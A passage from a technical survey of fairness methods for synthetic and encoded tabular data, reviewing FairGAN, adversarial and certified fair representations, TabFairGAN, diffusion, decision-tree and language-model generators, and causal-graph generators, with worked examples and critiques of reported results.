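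The averages rise only moderately, but the variation between datasets grows a lot, tripling for the decision tree. A publisher who checked only synthetic records would miss most of this variation.

A later test found a smaller improvement. In *DECAF*, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) ran FairGAN ten times on the Adult data, each time training a small neural network on the output and testing it on real records. The average gap fell from 0.180 with the original training data to 0.097, and the AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766. Data from an ordinary GAN with no fairness mechanism gave a slightly smaller gap, 0.089, but the AUC was 0.567, barely above chance, so a small gap can mean that the classifier has learned very little.

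FairGAN may have removed almost none of the bias in a second dataset, of credit applications, to which van Breugel and colleagues had added bias against one ethnic group. Their appendix gives a gap of 0.510 for FairGAN and 0.520 for a generator that makes no attempt at fairness. In the main text, however, they describe FairGAN as removing the bias about as well as their own method, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

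### Fairness relative to a population

van Breugel and colleagues build the difference between the two populations into their definition. Let P′ be the distribution of the synthetic records and P the distribution of the people about whom the model will make decisions. P′ is fair with respect to P if the best possible predictor of Y trained on P′ satisfies the chosen definition of fairness when applied to people from P.

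If P equals P′, the requirement is almost trivial, because a publisher can meet it by assigning S at random. The records in the counterexample are fair with respect to themselves but not to real applicants. Van Breugel and colleagues usually take P to be the distribution of the original, biased data.

They also prove a sufficient condition for demographic parity. The best predictor uses only the features that still help to predict Y in the synthetic data once all the others are known. If those features are jointly independent of S among real people, so are the predictions. The condition fails in the counterexample because the predictor uses x, which depends on sex among real applicants. A generator can therefore leave a proxy for sex in the data, provided the synthetic outcome does not depend on it. Their own generator removes this dependence by removing arrows from a causal graph.

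The definition assumes that users find the best predictor. Van Breugel and colleagues consider this possible if users choose a model flexible enough to learn any function and have enough synthetic records. The definition suits a publisher who expects users to care only about performance, but a user may prefer a linear model or a shallow decision tree. Suppose the synthetic outcome depends on a complicated combination of harmless features that happens to correlate with a proxy for sex. A flexible network would learn the combination and ignore the proxy, while a linear model might rely on the proxy. The definition also classifies distributions only as fair or unfair, and sets no limit on the gap of a predictor that is close to the best.

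The definition also doesn't cover users who want to discriminate. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, distinguish three kinds of decision maker: one who is malicious, one who cares only about accuracy, and one who wants to be fair. Synthetic data cannot stop a malicious decision maker from discriminating, because they will have each applicant's real features. In Xu and Zhang's experiment, a linear classifier predicted sex from the real Adult features with a balanced error rate of 0.154. A lender that approved exactly the applicants this classifier labelled as men would have a parity gap of 1 − 2 × 0.154 = 0.69, regardless of what data had been published.

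### A limit on every later classifier

An encoder can offer stronger protection if decision makers receive only the encodings. Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score limits the parity gap of any classifier that uses the encodings Z, even a malicious one.

Like Feldman and colleagues' argument, the proof turns a classifier into an adversary, which guesses that everyone hired is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. This adversary's score equals the firm's parity gap, so the gap can be no larger than the best adversary's score.

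A similar argument works for equalised odds if the adversary also receives Y. The adversary can then use the firm's decisions one way when Y = 1 and the opposite way when Y = 0, and its score equals the sum of the two differences in error rates.

However, training produces one particular adversary, whose score cannot exceed the best possible adversary's. If the trained adversary has a balanced accuracy (one minus its balanced error rate) of 0.55, its score is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. If a better network could reach 0.70, a classifier could have a gap of 0.40. Madras and colleagues warn that an owner with a weak adversary will underestimate how unfairly a vendor could act. Their check on medical records does not establish how large the gap could be, because they report a separate network's plain accuracy and the theorem needs balanced accuracy.

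### Attackers trained afterwards

Researchers test how much an adversary has missed by freezing the trained encoder and training a new network, the attacker, to guess S from the encoder's output. Moyer and colleagues did this on the Adult data in 2018. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports a more systematic test on Twitter messages.

They trained encoders on about 160,000 messages to predict either the mood of a message or whether it mentioned another user. S was the author's gender, age group or race, with race inferred mainly from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that guessing S at random would be right half of the time. The adversary's accuracy stayed near 50% throughout training, which looks like complete success. They then trained attackers on the encodings:

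| Encoder's task | S | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentioning a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentioning a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentioning a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information about race but very little about gender or age. By Madras and colleagues' theorem, an accuracy of 63.1% on balanced data means some classifier could have a parity gap of at least 0.26.

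The attackers had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same messages, but they worked against a fixed encoder, while the adversary faced one that changed at every step. On 166,000 messages not used to train the encoder, accuracy in guessing race from the mood encodings rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information.

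Stronger attackers can recover much more. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) attacked three adversarial encoders trained on the Adult data, with sex as S. LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer of eight neurons, and the new attacker had three layers of 200. Against the other two encoders, they first applied simple transformations to the encodings. The last row shows their own method.

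| Encoder | Attackers of the type used in training | New attackers | Computed limit for any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL looked perfect against its own kind of adversary but leaked the most of the four. If these accuracies are averages over men and women, as the 50.0% suggests, a malicious vendor using LAFTR's encodings could reach a gap of about 0.69, as large as a linear classifier could reach with the original features in Xu and Zhang's experiment.

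Some of the failure comes from the training procedure. Balunović and colleagues constructed a problem with a known encoding that hides S completely and still predicts Y almost without error. They ran adversarial training on it with 100 random seeds, and the training rarely found a fair encoding.

### What no fixed representation can guarantee

Even the best adversary measures leakage in only one population. Lechner and colleagues examine what happens when others apply a finished encoder to new populations and tasks. They assume that the decision maker sees only the encodings, both in training and when making decisions. They call an encoder fair only if every classifier that uses its output is fair, so a fair encoder would protect people even from a malicious decision maker.

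Their first result concerns demographic parity. Any classifier that does not treat everyone alike must treat some man and some woman differently, for example by accepting the man and rejecting the woman. If half of a population are men like him and half are women like her, the parity gap is 1. Any useful encoder allows at least one such classifier, so no useful encoder can guarantee demographic parity in every population.

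Lechner and colleagues give the example of university programmes, whose applicants differ from one programme and year to the next. They also describe an encoder trained on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, then used by a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other. This second example is weaker than the theorem, because the parity gap compares rates within each group and so changes only when different kinds of men or women apply, not when the group sizes change.

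The proof also uses an extreme population, and a small change in the population can reduce fairness only by a limited amount. If new people replace 5% of the men and 5% of the women, the total variation distance between the two groups' encodings and the limit on the parity gap can each rise by at most 0.10. Lechner and colleagues leave it to later research to find bounds of this kind, which would depend on how similar two tasks are.

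Their second result holds even if the population stays the same. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are suited to one job, while 50 men and 50 women are suited to another. If an encoder keeps enough information to predict suitability for both jobs perfectly, a malicious employer filling the second job could use the classifier for the first, which accepts 50% of men and 20% of women.

Equalised odds would require this classifier to accept the same share, a, of the men and women suited to the second job, and the same share, b, of those who are not. Half of each group is suited to the second job, so the classifier would have to accept (a + b)/2 of each group. It accepts 50% of the men and 20% of the women, so it violates equalised odds.

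Lechner and colleagues prove this for any two different tasks, unless men and women have equal success rates in both. They assume perfect prediction and outcomes that are fully determined by a person's features. They do not calculate how large the violation must be when predictions are good but imperfect. The theorem rules out guaranteed fairness but still allows improvement, so it is consistent with LAFTR's smaller average gap on ten new medical tasks.

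A third definition, predictive parity, requires that the share of accepted people who truly merit acceptance be the same in both groups. No encoder can guarantee this, even for a single task, unless the same share of each group merits acceptance overall. An employer can always ignore the encodings and accept everyone, so the shares among those accepted would equal the shares in each group as a whole.

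Earlier papers reported success because the methods' designers had access to the population in which they measured fairness, and to the true outcomes if the definition required them. *Fair Representation* (2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown tasks. It gives conditions under which a representation satisfies seven definitions of group fairness exactly, but these conditions can hold only when the two groups have equal success rates. When the rates differ, it offers approximate guarantees, with a trade-off between how fair the representation is and how well it separates people with different outcomes.

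### Certified representations

Certified methods are still restricted to one population. Instead of training an adversary, they calculate how well the best possible adversary could do on that population.

Balunović and colleagues use normalizing flows, which are neural networks that a program can run backwards, so that each encoding z corresponds to exactly one record x. This makes it possible to calculate how common an encoding is from how common the original record was:

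log p_Z(z) = log p(x) + log |det(∂x/∂z)|.

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x. Men and women each have their own flow, and training makes the two distributions of encodings more similar. The best adversary guesses whichever group has the higher probability at z. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the groups' encodings. The 61.1% limit in the table above therefore means that d, which is also the largest possible parity gap, is 0.22.

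The program estimates d from a sample, so the limit holds only with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence that the true d is no more than 0.05 above the estimate, the formula requires about 3,500 people from each group. A margin of 0.01 requires about 87,000 from each.

This confidence covers only sampling error. The formula for p_Z also needs p(x), the probability of each original record, which Balunović and colleagues have to estimate with another model in practice. If the estimated distribution for each group is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, the true d is at most ε above the calculated value. But ε is often impossible to compute, so the guarantee strictly applies only to the estimated population. The attack on the Adult data is reassuring because the attacker's 59.6% was below the limit, but one attack doesn't prove that the limit holds for every attacker.

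On the medical records that Madras and colleagues had used, the flows reduced d from 0.99 to 0.31. Accuracy on one new task stayed at 73.8%, and on another it fell from 75.4% to 73.1%. Accuracy fell much more on statistics about US communities, from 85% to 69%, as d fell from 1.00 to 0.23. The design also has two practical drawbacks. The encoder needs S for every new applicant, and anyone who has the encoder and knows an applicant's group can recover the whole original record.

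In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) remove the need to estimate p(x). They require a practical certificate to hold with high probability for the owner's dataset, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the type of classifier. The certified bound must also be below 1 on real data, because a parity gap cannot exceed 1.

Their encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same encoding. Zemel's prototypes are also limited in number, but that encoder describes each person by a list of probabilities, which can take endlessly many values. With cells, the owner only has to count. Suppose a tree sorts people as follows:

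| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of women | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The best adversary predicts "man" in the first cell and "woman" in the other two. Its balanced accuracy is (0.50 + 0.35 + 0.30)/2 = 0.575, so no classifier can have a gap above 2 × 0.575 − 1 = 0.15. A firm would reach that limit by hiring everyone in the first cell and nobody else.

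These shares come from a sample, so Jovanović and colleagues put confidence intervals around them and calculate an upper limit, S*, on the best adversary's balanced accuracy. (S* does not refer to the protected attribute.) The certificate is T* = 2S* − 1, so if S* were 0.60 in this example, T* would be 0.20. The certificate holds with probability 1 − ε over the choice of sample, so with ε = 0.05 the limit would be false for at most one dataset in 20. Using more cells preserves more information about each person but leaves fewer people in each cell, which widens the intervals.

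In tests on several real datasets, the certificates were well below 1. Some were even lower than the gaps researchers had measured for earlier encoders. This is a strong result because a certificate holds for every possible classifier, not just the one tested.

The owner does not need to know what the population looks like, but the certificate holds only if future applicants come from the same population as the sample. It therefore does not contradict Lechner and colleagues' first result. Their second result also still applies, because although Jovanović and colleagues can adapt the certificate to equalised odds by counting people with each outcome separately, the owner then needs the outcomes for the task in question.

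### Testing on real people without knowing their group

Fairness certificates for encodings do not cover a classifier that is trained on synthetic records and then used on unaltered applications. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) note that fair training data do not guarantee an unbiased model, and conclude that testing is essential. But a bank may not have the data on its applicants' race or sex that it needs to test its model for bias.

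They generate synthetic data for the test instead of for training. A bank might have records of savings, occupation and loan outcomes, while a census table links occupation to race. In the simplest version, the program draws an occupation. For that occupation, it then draws savings and a loan outcome from the bank's records, and race from the census table. The bank runs its model on the combined records and measures the gap between racial groups.

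Ramineni and colleagues tried this on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data by splitting each dataset into two tables that shared one column. Fairness measures computed on the synthetic test records were close to those computed on real ones.

The simplest version assumes that, among people with the same occupation, race is unrelated to savings and loan outcomes. If black and white applicants in the same occupation differ in their savings, the synthetic records lose that difference, and the test can miss discrimination that works through it. In one of the tests on the Adult data, this assumption was unusually safe for sex because the shared column distinguishes husbands from wives. Occupation is a much weaker predictor of race, so a bank could not expect the same accuracy.

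## Later generators with a fairness penalty or fair sampling

FairGAN's training compares synthetic men with synthetic women but doesn't account for how a classifier trained on the data will treat real people. Some later generators add a fairness penalty to the training loss. Others control which kinds of records they draw after training, or change only the outcome column.

### A classifier trained with the generator

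In their 2019 paper on FairGAN+, Xu, Zhang and two colleagues concede that fair training data cannot guarantee a fair classifier. FairGAN+ therefore trains a classifier, a logistic regression, together with the generator. Its objective adds a third part to FairGAN's two:

V = V₁ + λV₂ + μV₃.

As before, V₁ measures how well one discriminator recognises real records, and V₂ measures how well a second guesses S. V₃ measures how well a third guesses S from the classifier's prediction alone. Training adjusts the classifier to lower V₃ and, through a separate term, to predict Y correctly on real and synthetic records. For equalised odds, the third discriminator also receives Y, as LAFTR's adversary does.

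FairGAN's generator produces the outcome Y along with the features X, whereas FairGAN+ draws Y and the protected attribute S independently, at their real frequencies, and generates only X. The independent draw closes the parity gap in the data by itself. On the Adult dataset, a GAN with the same draw but no fairness discriminator produced synthetic records with a parity gap of 0.012, against 0.011 for FairGAN+. Xu and colleagues credit the fairness discriminator with the small gap, but these figures don't support that. The discriminator probably did make sex harder to predict from the features, since the balanced error rate was 0.196 without it and 0.387 with it.

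The classifiers were evaluated on real Adult records. Adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method, trains a classifier on real data against an adversary.

| Classifier | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 0.183 | 0.845 |
| Trained on FairGAN's data | 0.090 | 0.826 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.076 | 0.790 |
| FairGAN+ | 0.014 | 0.818 |

FairGAN's data widened the equal opportunity gap from 0.102, with real training data, to 0.147. The version of FairGAN+ for equalised odds reduced it to 0.031.

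The third discriminator constrains only the built-in classifier, so this part of FairGAN+ is in-processing. An outside user of the data would train a new classifier on the records FairGAN+ generates, but Xu and colleagues did not do this. They say the built-in classifier is guaranteed to be fair, but their evidence is five training runs on one dataset, and they do not describe any held-out test records.

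### A parity penalty in a Wasserstein GAN

*TabFairGAN* (Rajabi and Garibay, 2021) trains its generator against a single opponent and uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the synthetic records would have to move to match the real ones. An ordinary GAN in effect minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays at log 2 as long as the two distributions do not overlap. Suppose everyone in the real data works 40 hours a week and every synthetic person works 20. If the synthetic figure rises to 30, the Wasserstein distance falls from 20 to 10, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is still log 2, so it gives the generator no signal that it has improved.

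To estimate this distance, TabFairGAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that gives each record a score instead of a probability. Training the critic widens the difference between the average scores of real and synthetic records, while a penalty keeps the slope of the score close to 1. If the slope never exceeds 1, the largest possible difference in average scores equals the Wasserstein distance. A well-trained critic therefore still gives the generator a useful gradient, whereas a discriminator that becomes too accurate may give almost none. Rajabi and Garibay also expect less mode dropping, in which a generator leaves out some kinds of record.

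Training has two phases. In the first, the generator only tries to raise the critic's average score C for its records. In the second, its loss also includes the parity gap in the synthetic outcomes:

V_G = −E[C(x, y, s)] + λ_f × (E[y | man] − E[y | woman]).

On the Adult data, the first phase lasted 170 epochs and the second 30, with λ_f = 0.5.

The penalty has two weaknesses. It keeps falling after the gap reaches zero, so the generator can lower its loss further by giving women more positive outcomes than men, and only the critic counteracts this. When Le Quy and colleagues ran TabFairGAN on the Adult data with race as S, the gap in outcomes went from 0.104 to −0.753. The penalty also doesn't cover the features, so proxies for S can stay as informative about S as before.

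Rajabi and Garibay trained decision trees on the synthetic data and tested them on real data. They used the Adult data, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, COMPAS (with the tool's risk score as Y) and US law students' grades. Their only fairness baseline was Feldman's feature repair. In each pair of figures, TabFairGAN is first and the repair is second.

| Dataset and S | Gap in real outcomes | Gap in TabFairGAN's outcomes | Tree's gap on real people | Tree's accuracy |
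|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 / 0.121 | 0.773 / 0.793 |
| Bank, age | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 / 0.050 | 0.854 / 0.776 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 / 0.205 | 0.860 / 0.893 |
| Law school, race | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 / 0.289 | 0.847 / 0.892 |

Outcomes are nearly balanced between groups in every synthetic dataset, but the decisions of trees trained on them are not. On COMPAS, the gap in the tree's decisions was more than 20 times the gap in its training data. Rajabi and Garibay attribute this to the column for each defendant's supervision level, which has a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score and acts as a proxy for race.

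The comparison with Feldman's repair is a weak test. Rajabi and Garibay count the smaller parity gap in TabFairGAN's data as an advantage, but the repair is designed to change the features and leave outcomes alone. They also describe testing decision trees trained on repaired data on held-out records, but don't mention repairing those records, which the method requires. *TabFairGAN* (2022), the journal version, adds that they chose the repair strength that gave the repair its best fairness figures. They present TabFairGAN as more stable than FairGAN, but did not test FairGAN, massaging or reweighing.

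### Penalising a classifier's predictions

FairFinGAN, which Le Quy and colleagues designed for financial data, keeps TabFairGAN's two phases but changes the penalty. They first train a neural network, H, on the real records and freeze it. In the second phase, the generator's loss is

−E[C] + λ × |H's average prediction for women − H's average prediction for men|,

with both averages taken over synthetic people. A second version adds up the corresponding differences for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, to match equalised odds.

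The absolute value makes zero the best gap. Because H has learned the old decisions, including their use of proxies, the penalty pushes the generator to change the features H relies on. But in the parity version, the penalty no longer covers the synthetic outcomes, and users will train their own classifiers on those outcomes. On the Adult data, with sex as S, the gap in the outcomes was 0.137 in the parity version and 0.199 in the equalised odds version, the same as in the real data. With race as S, the parity version produced a gap of −0.653.

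Le Quy and colleagues used five datasets: Adult, the Dutch census, German credit, and one each on credit cards and credit scoring. Results varied widely between datasets. The parity version cut the gap in outcomes from 0.075 to 0.012 on German credit, but only from 0.299 to 0.292 on the Dutch census. CTGAN, a widely used generator with no fairness mechanism, had a smaller gap on the Dutch census, at 0.241. The only baselines were CTGAN and TabFairGAN.

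The classifier results are hard to use because Le Quy and colleagues appear to have tested on synthetic records. In the German credit experiment, the logistic regressions trained on data from CTGAN and from FairFinGAN's parity version each gave everyone the same prediction, yet the paper lists accuracies of 0.813 and 0.735. If both had been tested on the same real people, their accuracies would be equal or add up to 1. Both have a parity gap of zero only because their predictions never vary.

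### Balanced sampling from a diffusion model

Another approach is to choose S and Y for each synthetic person and have a diffusion model fill in the rest. *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a generator, which later papers call FairTabDDPM. The program adds noise to numbers in the usual way, and at each step it has a small chance of replacing a categorical value with a random one. The network works on an encoding of the record.

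To steer the result, they use classifier-free guidance. The network estimates the noise in a record both with and without a condition c, such as "high income", and the program combines the estimates:

estimate = ε(x) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

With w = 1, this is the ordinary estimate under the condition, and a larger w makes the record more typical of that condition. Yang and colleagues add a similar term for S. To keep S from distorting the record too much, they start this term only after some of the steps and switch it off wherever the estimates based on Y and on S differ by more than a set threshold.

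After training, the program draws Y at its real frequency and S with equal probability for each group, independently of Y. If the network generates records that match both values, the parity gap in the data is close to zero without any fairness penalty. In the hiring file, 35% of synthetic men and 35% of synthetic women would be hired.

This closely resembles reweighing. If the network learned the features of each combination of S and Y perfectly, its output would contain the same kinds of hired women as the real file, but more of them, just as reweighing gives the real ones larger weights. The proxies would remain, so a classifier could still reject every woman. Yang and colleagues did not use reweighing as a baseline. Their two fairness baselines were TabFairGAN and Fair Class Balancing, which creates new records by interpolating between similar real ones.

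They trained CatBoost, a strong classifier for tables, on synthetic versions of Adult, Bank and COMPAS, and tested it on real records. They measured fairness by two ratios. The demographic parity ratio is the lower group's positive rate divided by the higher group's, as in the 80% rule. The equalised odds ratio is the smaller of the corresponding ratios for true and false positive rates. They report an average improvement of more than 10% over existing methods on these measures. The average AUC was 0.847, compared with 0.860 for TabSyn, a leading diffusion generator with no fairness mechanism, and 0.891 for real training data. The loss was larger for the distributions of single columns, where the average error was 11.9%, compared with 1.5% for TabSyn.

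### Keeping fairness out of training

Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, argue against trading off fairness and reconstruction in one loss. They first tried penalizing differences between the groups' encodings and correlation between S and the rebuilt records, but this made the data worse and hardly any fairer. They reason that an autoencoder trained only to rebuild records can do that well, and that the user can adjust fairness later without retraining it.

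The first stage is an autoencoder that represents each record with eight codes from a learned list of 1,024. The decoder rebuilds the record from these codes and S, and a discriminator checks whether the result looks real. The second stage is a diffusion model that learns to remove noise from a record, given the first stage's reconstruction and S. During training, the program hides S 30% of the time to allow guidance later.

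Generating a record takes three steps:

1. The program draws S by a fair coin toss.
2. It picks eight codes at random, and the decoder turns them and S into a rough record.
3. The diffusion model refines this record in 50 steps, given S.

The coin toss changes how many men and women the data contain but leaves each group's rate of positive outcomes to the model. It therefore does not produce demographic parity by construction, although Nagesh and colleagues state that it does. The hiring file already has equal numbers of men and women, so even a model that learned it perfectly would generate data in which 50% of men and 20% of women are hired. Stronger guidance makes records more typical of their group, whereas Nagesh and colleagues state that guidance draws the two groups' distributions together. In any case, they set the guidance weight to 1, where the formula reduces to the ordinary estimate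 for the chosen group. They concede that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

Even so, the measured fairness was high. The table gives averages over Adult, Bank and COMPAS. Nagesh and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the earlier benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

| Training data | Demographic parity ratio | Equalised odds ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.462 | 0.402 | 0.891 |
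| TabSyn | 0.438 | 0.386 | 0.860 |
| GReaT (a language model) | 0.482 | 0.359 | 0.769 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.447 | 0.416 | 0.816 |
| Fair Class Balancing | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.864 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.708 |

The low AUC is the most likely explanation. On COMPAS it was 0.609, not far above chance, and a classifier that has learned little has few patterns that could lead it to treat groups differently. The results also varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24 for the parity ratio on individual datasets. For each run and each measure, Nagesh and colleagues reported the better result from two classifiers, so the fairness and AUC figures in the table may come from different classifiers. On COMPAS, 81% of the synthetic records were closer to a training record than to a held-out one, compared with an ideal of 50%, which suggests that the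 model had partly memorised real people's records.

Their headline gains of 47% and 100% over FairTabDDPM are unreliable. They report exactly the same fairness figures on Bank and COMPAS for FairTabDDPM as for TabDDPM, an ordinary diffusion model. This looks like a copying error. They also describe FairTabDDPM as adding a fairness penalty to training, but Yang and colleagues' loss contains none. Compared with Fair Class Balancing, the best other method in the table, the gain is about 25% on each measure, and AUC is 0.156 lower.

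### Decision trees, one column at a time

Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025), in *TABFAIRGDT*, use no neural network. Their program builds a table column by column:

1. It draws the first column at random from the real values.
2. For each later column, it trains a decision tree on the real records to predict that column from the ones before it.
3. It sends each synthetic record down the tree to a leaf, the end point of a branch, and draws the new value from the real values in that leaf.

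The program generates all the features first, then S, then Y. Only the last step involves fairness. That step builds on a 2010 method by Kamiran, Calders and Mykola Pechenizkiy for relabelling the leaves of a tree that predicts Y.

Suppose such a tree for the hiring file, with its 100 men and 100 women, has these two leaves, both of which predict "hire":

| | Men | Women | Hired | Fall in gap if relabelled | Loss of accuracy if relabelled |
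|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 15 | 5 | 16 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Leaf B | 12 | 8 | 11 of 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Relabelling leaf A as "reject" would turn away 15% of all men and 5% of all women and narrow the gap by 0.10. The tree would then classify four of the 20 people correctly instead of 16, a loss of 12 correct predictions out of 200. Leaf B gives a larger reduction in the gap for each point of accuracy lost, so the program selects it first. It keeps selecting leaves until relabelling all the selected ones would bring the tree's parity gap to zero.

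The program does not actually relabel the selected leaves. It changes the probability p of drawing a positive outcome there to

p′ = (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p).

In leaf A, p is 0.8. It falls to 0.62 with λ = 0.3 and to 0.2 with λ = 1. (Panagiotou and colleagues print 0 for λ = 1, which does not follow from their formula.) The more common outcome in the leaf changes only when λ is above 0.5. With λ = 0.3, most synthetic people in leaf A still have the positive outcome, so a classifier flexible enough to recover the leaf would still accept everyone in it.

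Like massaging, this edits outcomes and leaves the proxies in the features, but it has the advantage of keeping the features realistic. In the real Adult records, no man is a "wife" and no woman is a "husband", but TabFairGAN and the other deep generators in the comparison all produced such combinations. Panagiotou and colleagues point out that impossible combinations may improve fairness by confusing a classifier, but could do harm in medical data, for example by recording pregnancies in men.

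They compared the method with five others on six datasets: Adult, the Dutch census, Bank, a second US census file, and newer census data from Utah and Alabama. They trained LightGBM, another strong classifier for tables, with λ = 1 and tested it on real records. The table gives average changes relative to real training data. The figures for TabularARGN, a commercial neural generator that also fills in one column at a time, are calculated from the separate results. CuTS is a GAN-based generator with a user-chosen objective, FSMOTE adds interpolated records, and PreFair is a private generator based on a causal graph.

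| Method | Change in parity gap | Change in AUC | Datasets in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABFAIRGDT | −48% | −1.9% | 6 |
| TabularARGN | −42% | −1.9% | 6 |
| CuTS | −45% | −5.6% | 5 |
| FSMOTE | −25% | −0.5% | 3 |
| PreFair | −67% | −15.7% | 4 |
| TabFairGAN | +26% | −9.5% | 6 |

The averages for FSMOTE and TabFairGAN are not comparable. Panagiotou and colleagues say they exclude datasets on which a method failed, either by losing over 30% of its AUC or by not reducing the gap. Judging by the results for individual datasets, they did this for FSMOTE but not for TabFairGAN. With all six datasets included, FSMOTE's gap rises by about 3%. With only the four on which TabFairGAN worked, its gap falls by about 56% and its AUC by about 5%.

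TabularARGN comes closest to the trees, with a smaller gap than theirs on three of the six datasets. The trees' lead comes mostly from the Dutch census, where they cut the gap from 0.188 to 0.062, while TabularARGN cut it to 0.144. Panagiotou and colleagues didn't test massaging or reweighing, the simplest methods that also leave the features unchanged.

The gain in speed is clearer. For 10,000 records with ten columns, the trees took 1.05 seconds in total on an ordinary processor. TabularARGN took 10.8 seconds, TabFairGAN 72 and CuTS 883, with a graphics card for the methods that could use one. Across nine table sizes, the trees took 72% less time than TabularARGN on average. They are faster because the program can train them in parallel. But it has to generate the columns in order, which took 174 seconds for 50,000 records with 500 columns, compared with 32 seconds for TabularARGN.

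### Asking a language model for records

A large language model can generate a synthetic table without training on the full dataset. In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 hospital records from a cohort of 418,640 in MIMIC-IV, a US clinical database. S was whether the patient was white or black, and Y was whether the stay lasted more than four days. They told GPT-4o each column's role in a causal model of fairness and asked it for new, varied records that resembled the examples.

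An XGBoost classifier was trained on the synthetic data and tested on real patients. One measure, reported as "fairness through unawareness", was the average change in a prediction when the patient's recorded race was switched.

| Training data | Change when race is switched | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.851 |
| DECAF (a causal GAN) | 0.097 | 0.012 | 0.816 |
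| CLLM (another language-model method) | 0.081 | 0.024 | 0.639 |
| FairTabGen | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.644 |

FairTabGen has the lowest scores on both fairness measures. On the first, it improves on real data by 40%, although the abstract gives 50%. Logistic regression trained on the real records scored 0.00 on the same measure, with an AUC of 0.78, so a user could do better by choosing another classifier. FairTabGen's AUC is much lower, so it is again unclear whether its classifier is fair or has just learned little.

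The model also changed the racial mix of the data. White patients made up 82% of the real records but 51% of the synthetic ones, and the share of black patients rose from 18% to 49%. The balance between men and women hardly changed. If the 200 examples had the same racial mix as the full cohort, GPT-4o extrapolated almost half of its output from about 36 black patients. Equal numbers may help a classifier learn about a small group, but anyone who used the synthetic data to estimate how many black patients the hospital treats would greatly overestimate the number.

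Other tests found that language models can carry over bias from real records or add to it. CLLM nearly doubled the effect of switching a patient's race, even though its parity gap was smaller than with real data. GReaT, which fine-tunes a language model on table rows written out as text, has no fairness mechanism. Nagesh and colleagues list figures for the diffusion benchmark in which GReaT's data lowered the demographic parity ratio from 0.309 to 0.249 on Adult and from 0.675 to 0.624 on COMPAS, making classifiers less fair, but raised it from 0.402 to 0.572 on Bank. None of these experiments varied only the bias in the examples, so it is unclear how much bias the models copied from the records and how much they had already learned from their training text.

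## Generators built on a causal graph

A parity gap in lending can arise because a bank marks down black applicants directly, refuses loans in the neighbourhoods where many of them live, or favours qualifications that fewer of them have. FairGAN and most of its successors treat these causes alike, because they only compare the groups' records or outcomes. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. A generator built on such a graph can remove the influence of the neighbourhood while keeping that of the qualifications.

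### A loan graph with numbers

Suppose race influences an applicant's postcode and qualifications, and all three influence the loan decision. Half of the applicants are white and half are black. The bank favours certain postcodes, where 80% of the white applicants and 40% of the black applicants live. Of the white applicants 60% are well qualified, and of the black applicants 40%. The chance of a loan is

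0.20 + 0.40 (if well qualified) + 0.30 (if in a favoured postcode) − 0.10 (if black).

The bank then approves 68% of white and 38% of black applicants. Qualifications account for 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 of the 0.30 gap, postcodes for 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and race itself for 0.10.

A causal generator fills in each record's values in the order of the graph's arrows. For example, it draws a race, then a postcode and qualifications that depend on race, and then a loan decision that depends on all three. To prevent redlining (refusing loans to people in certain areas), the generator cuts the arrow from postcode to loan. The synthetic person still has a postcode, but it no longer affects the decision.

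It matters which arrow is cut. Cutting the arrow from race to postcode would also reduce the gap in the synthetic data by 0.12. But the synthetic loans would still depend on postcode, so a classifier trained on them would learn to use it, and real postcodes would still reveal race.

### CFGAN

*Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of these generators, CFGAN, which adds a causal graph to FairGAN's design. Its generator has a small network for each column, which takes as input the columns that influence that column. A second copy of the generator shares its weights and random numbers but sets everyone's sex first to "man" and then to "woman".

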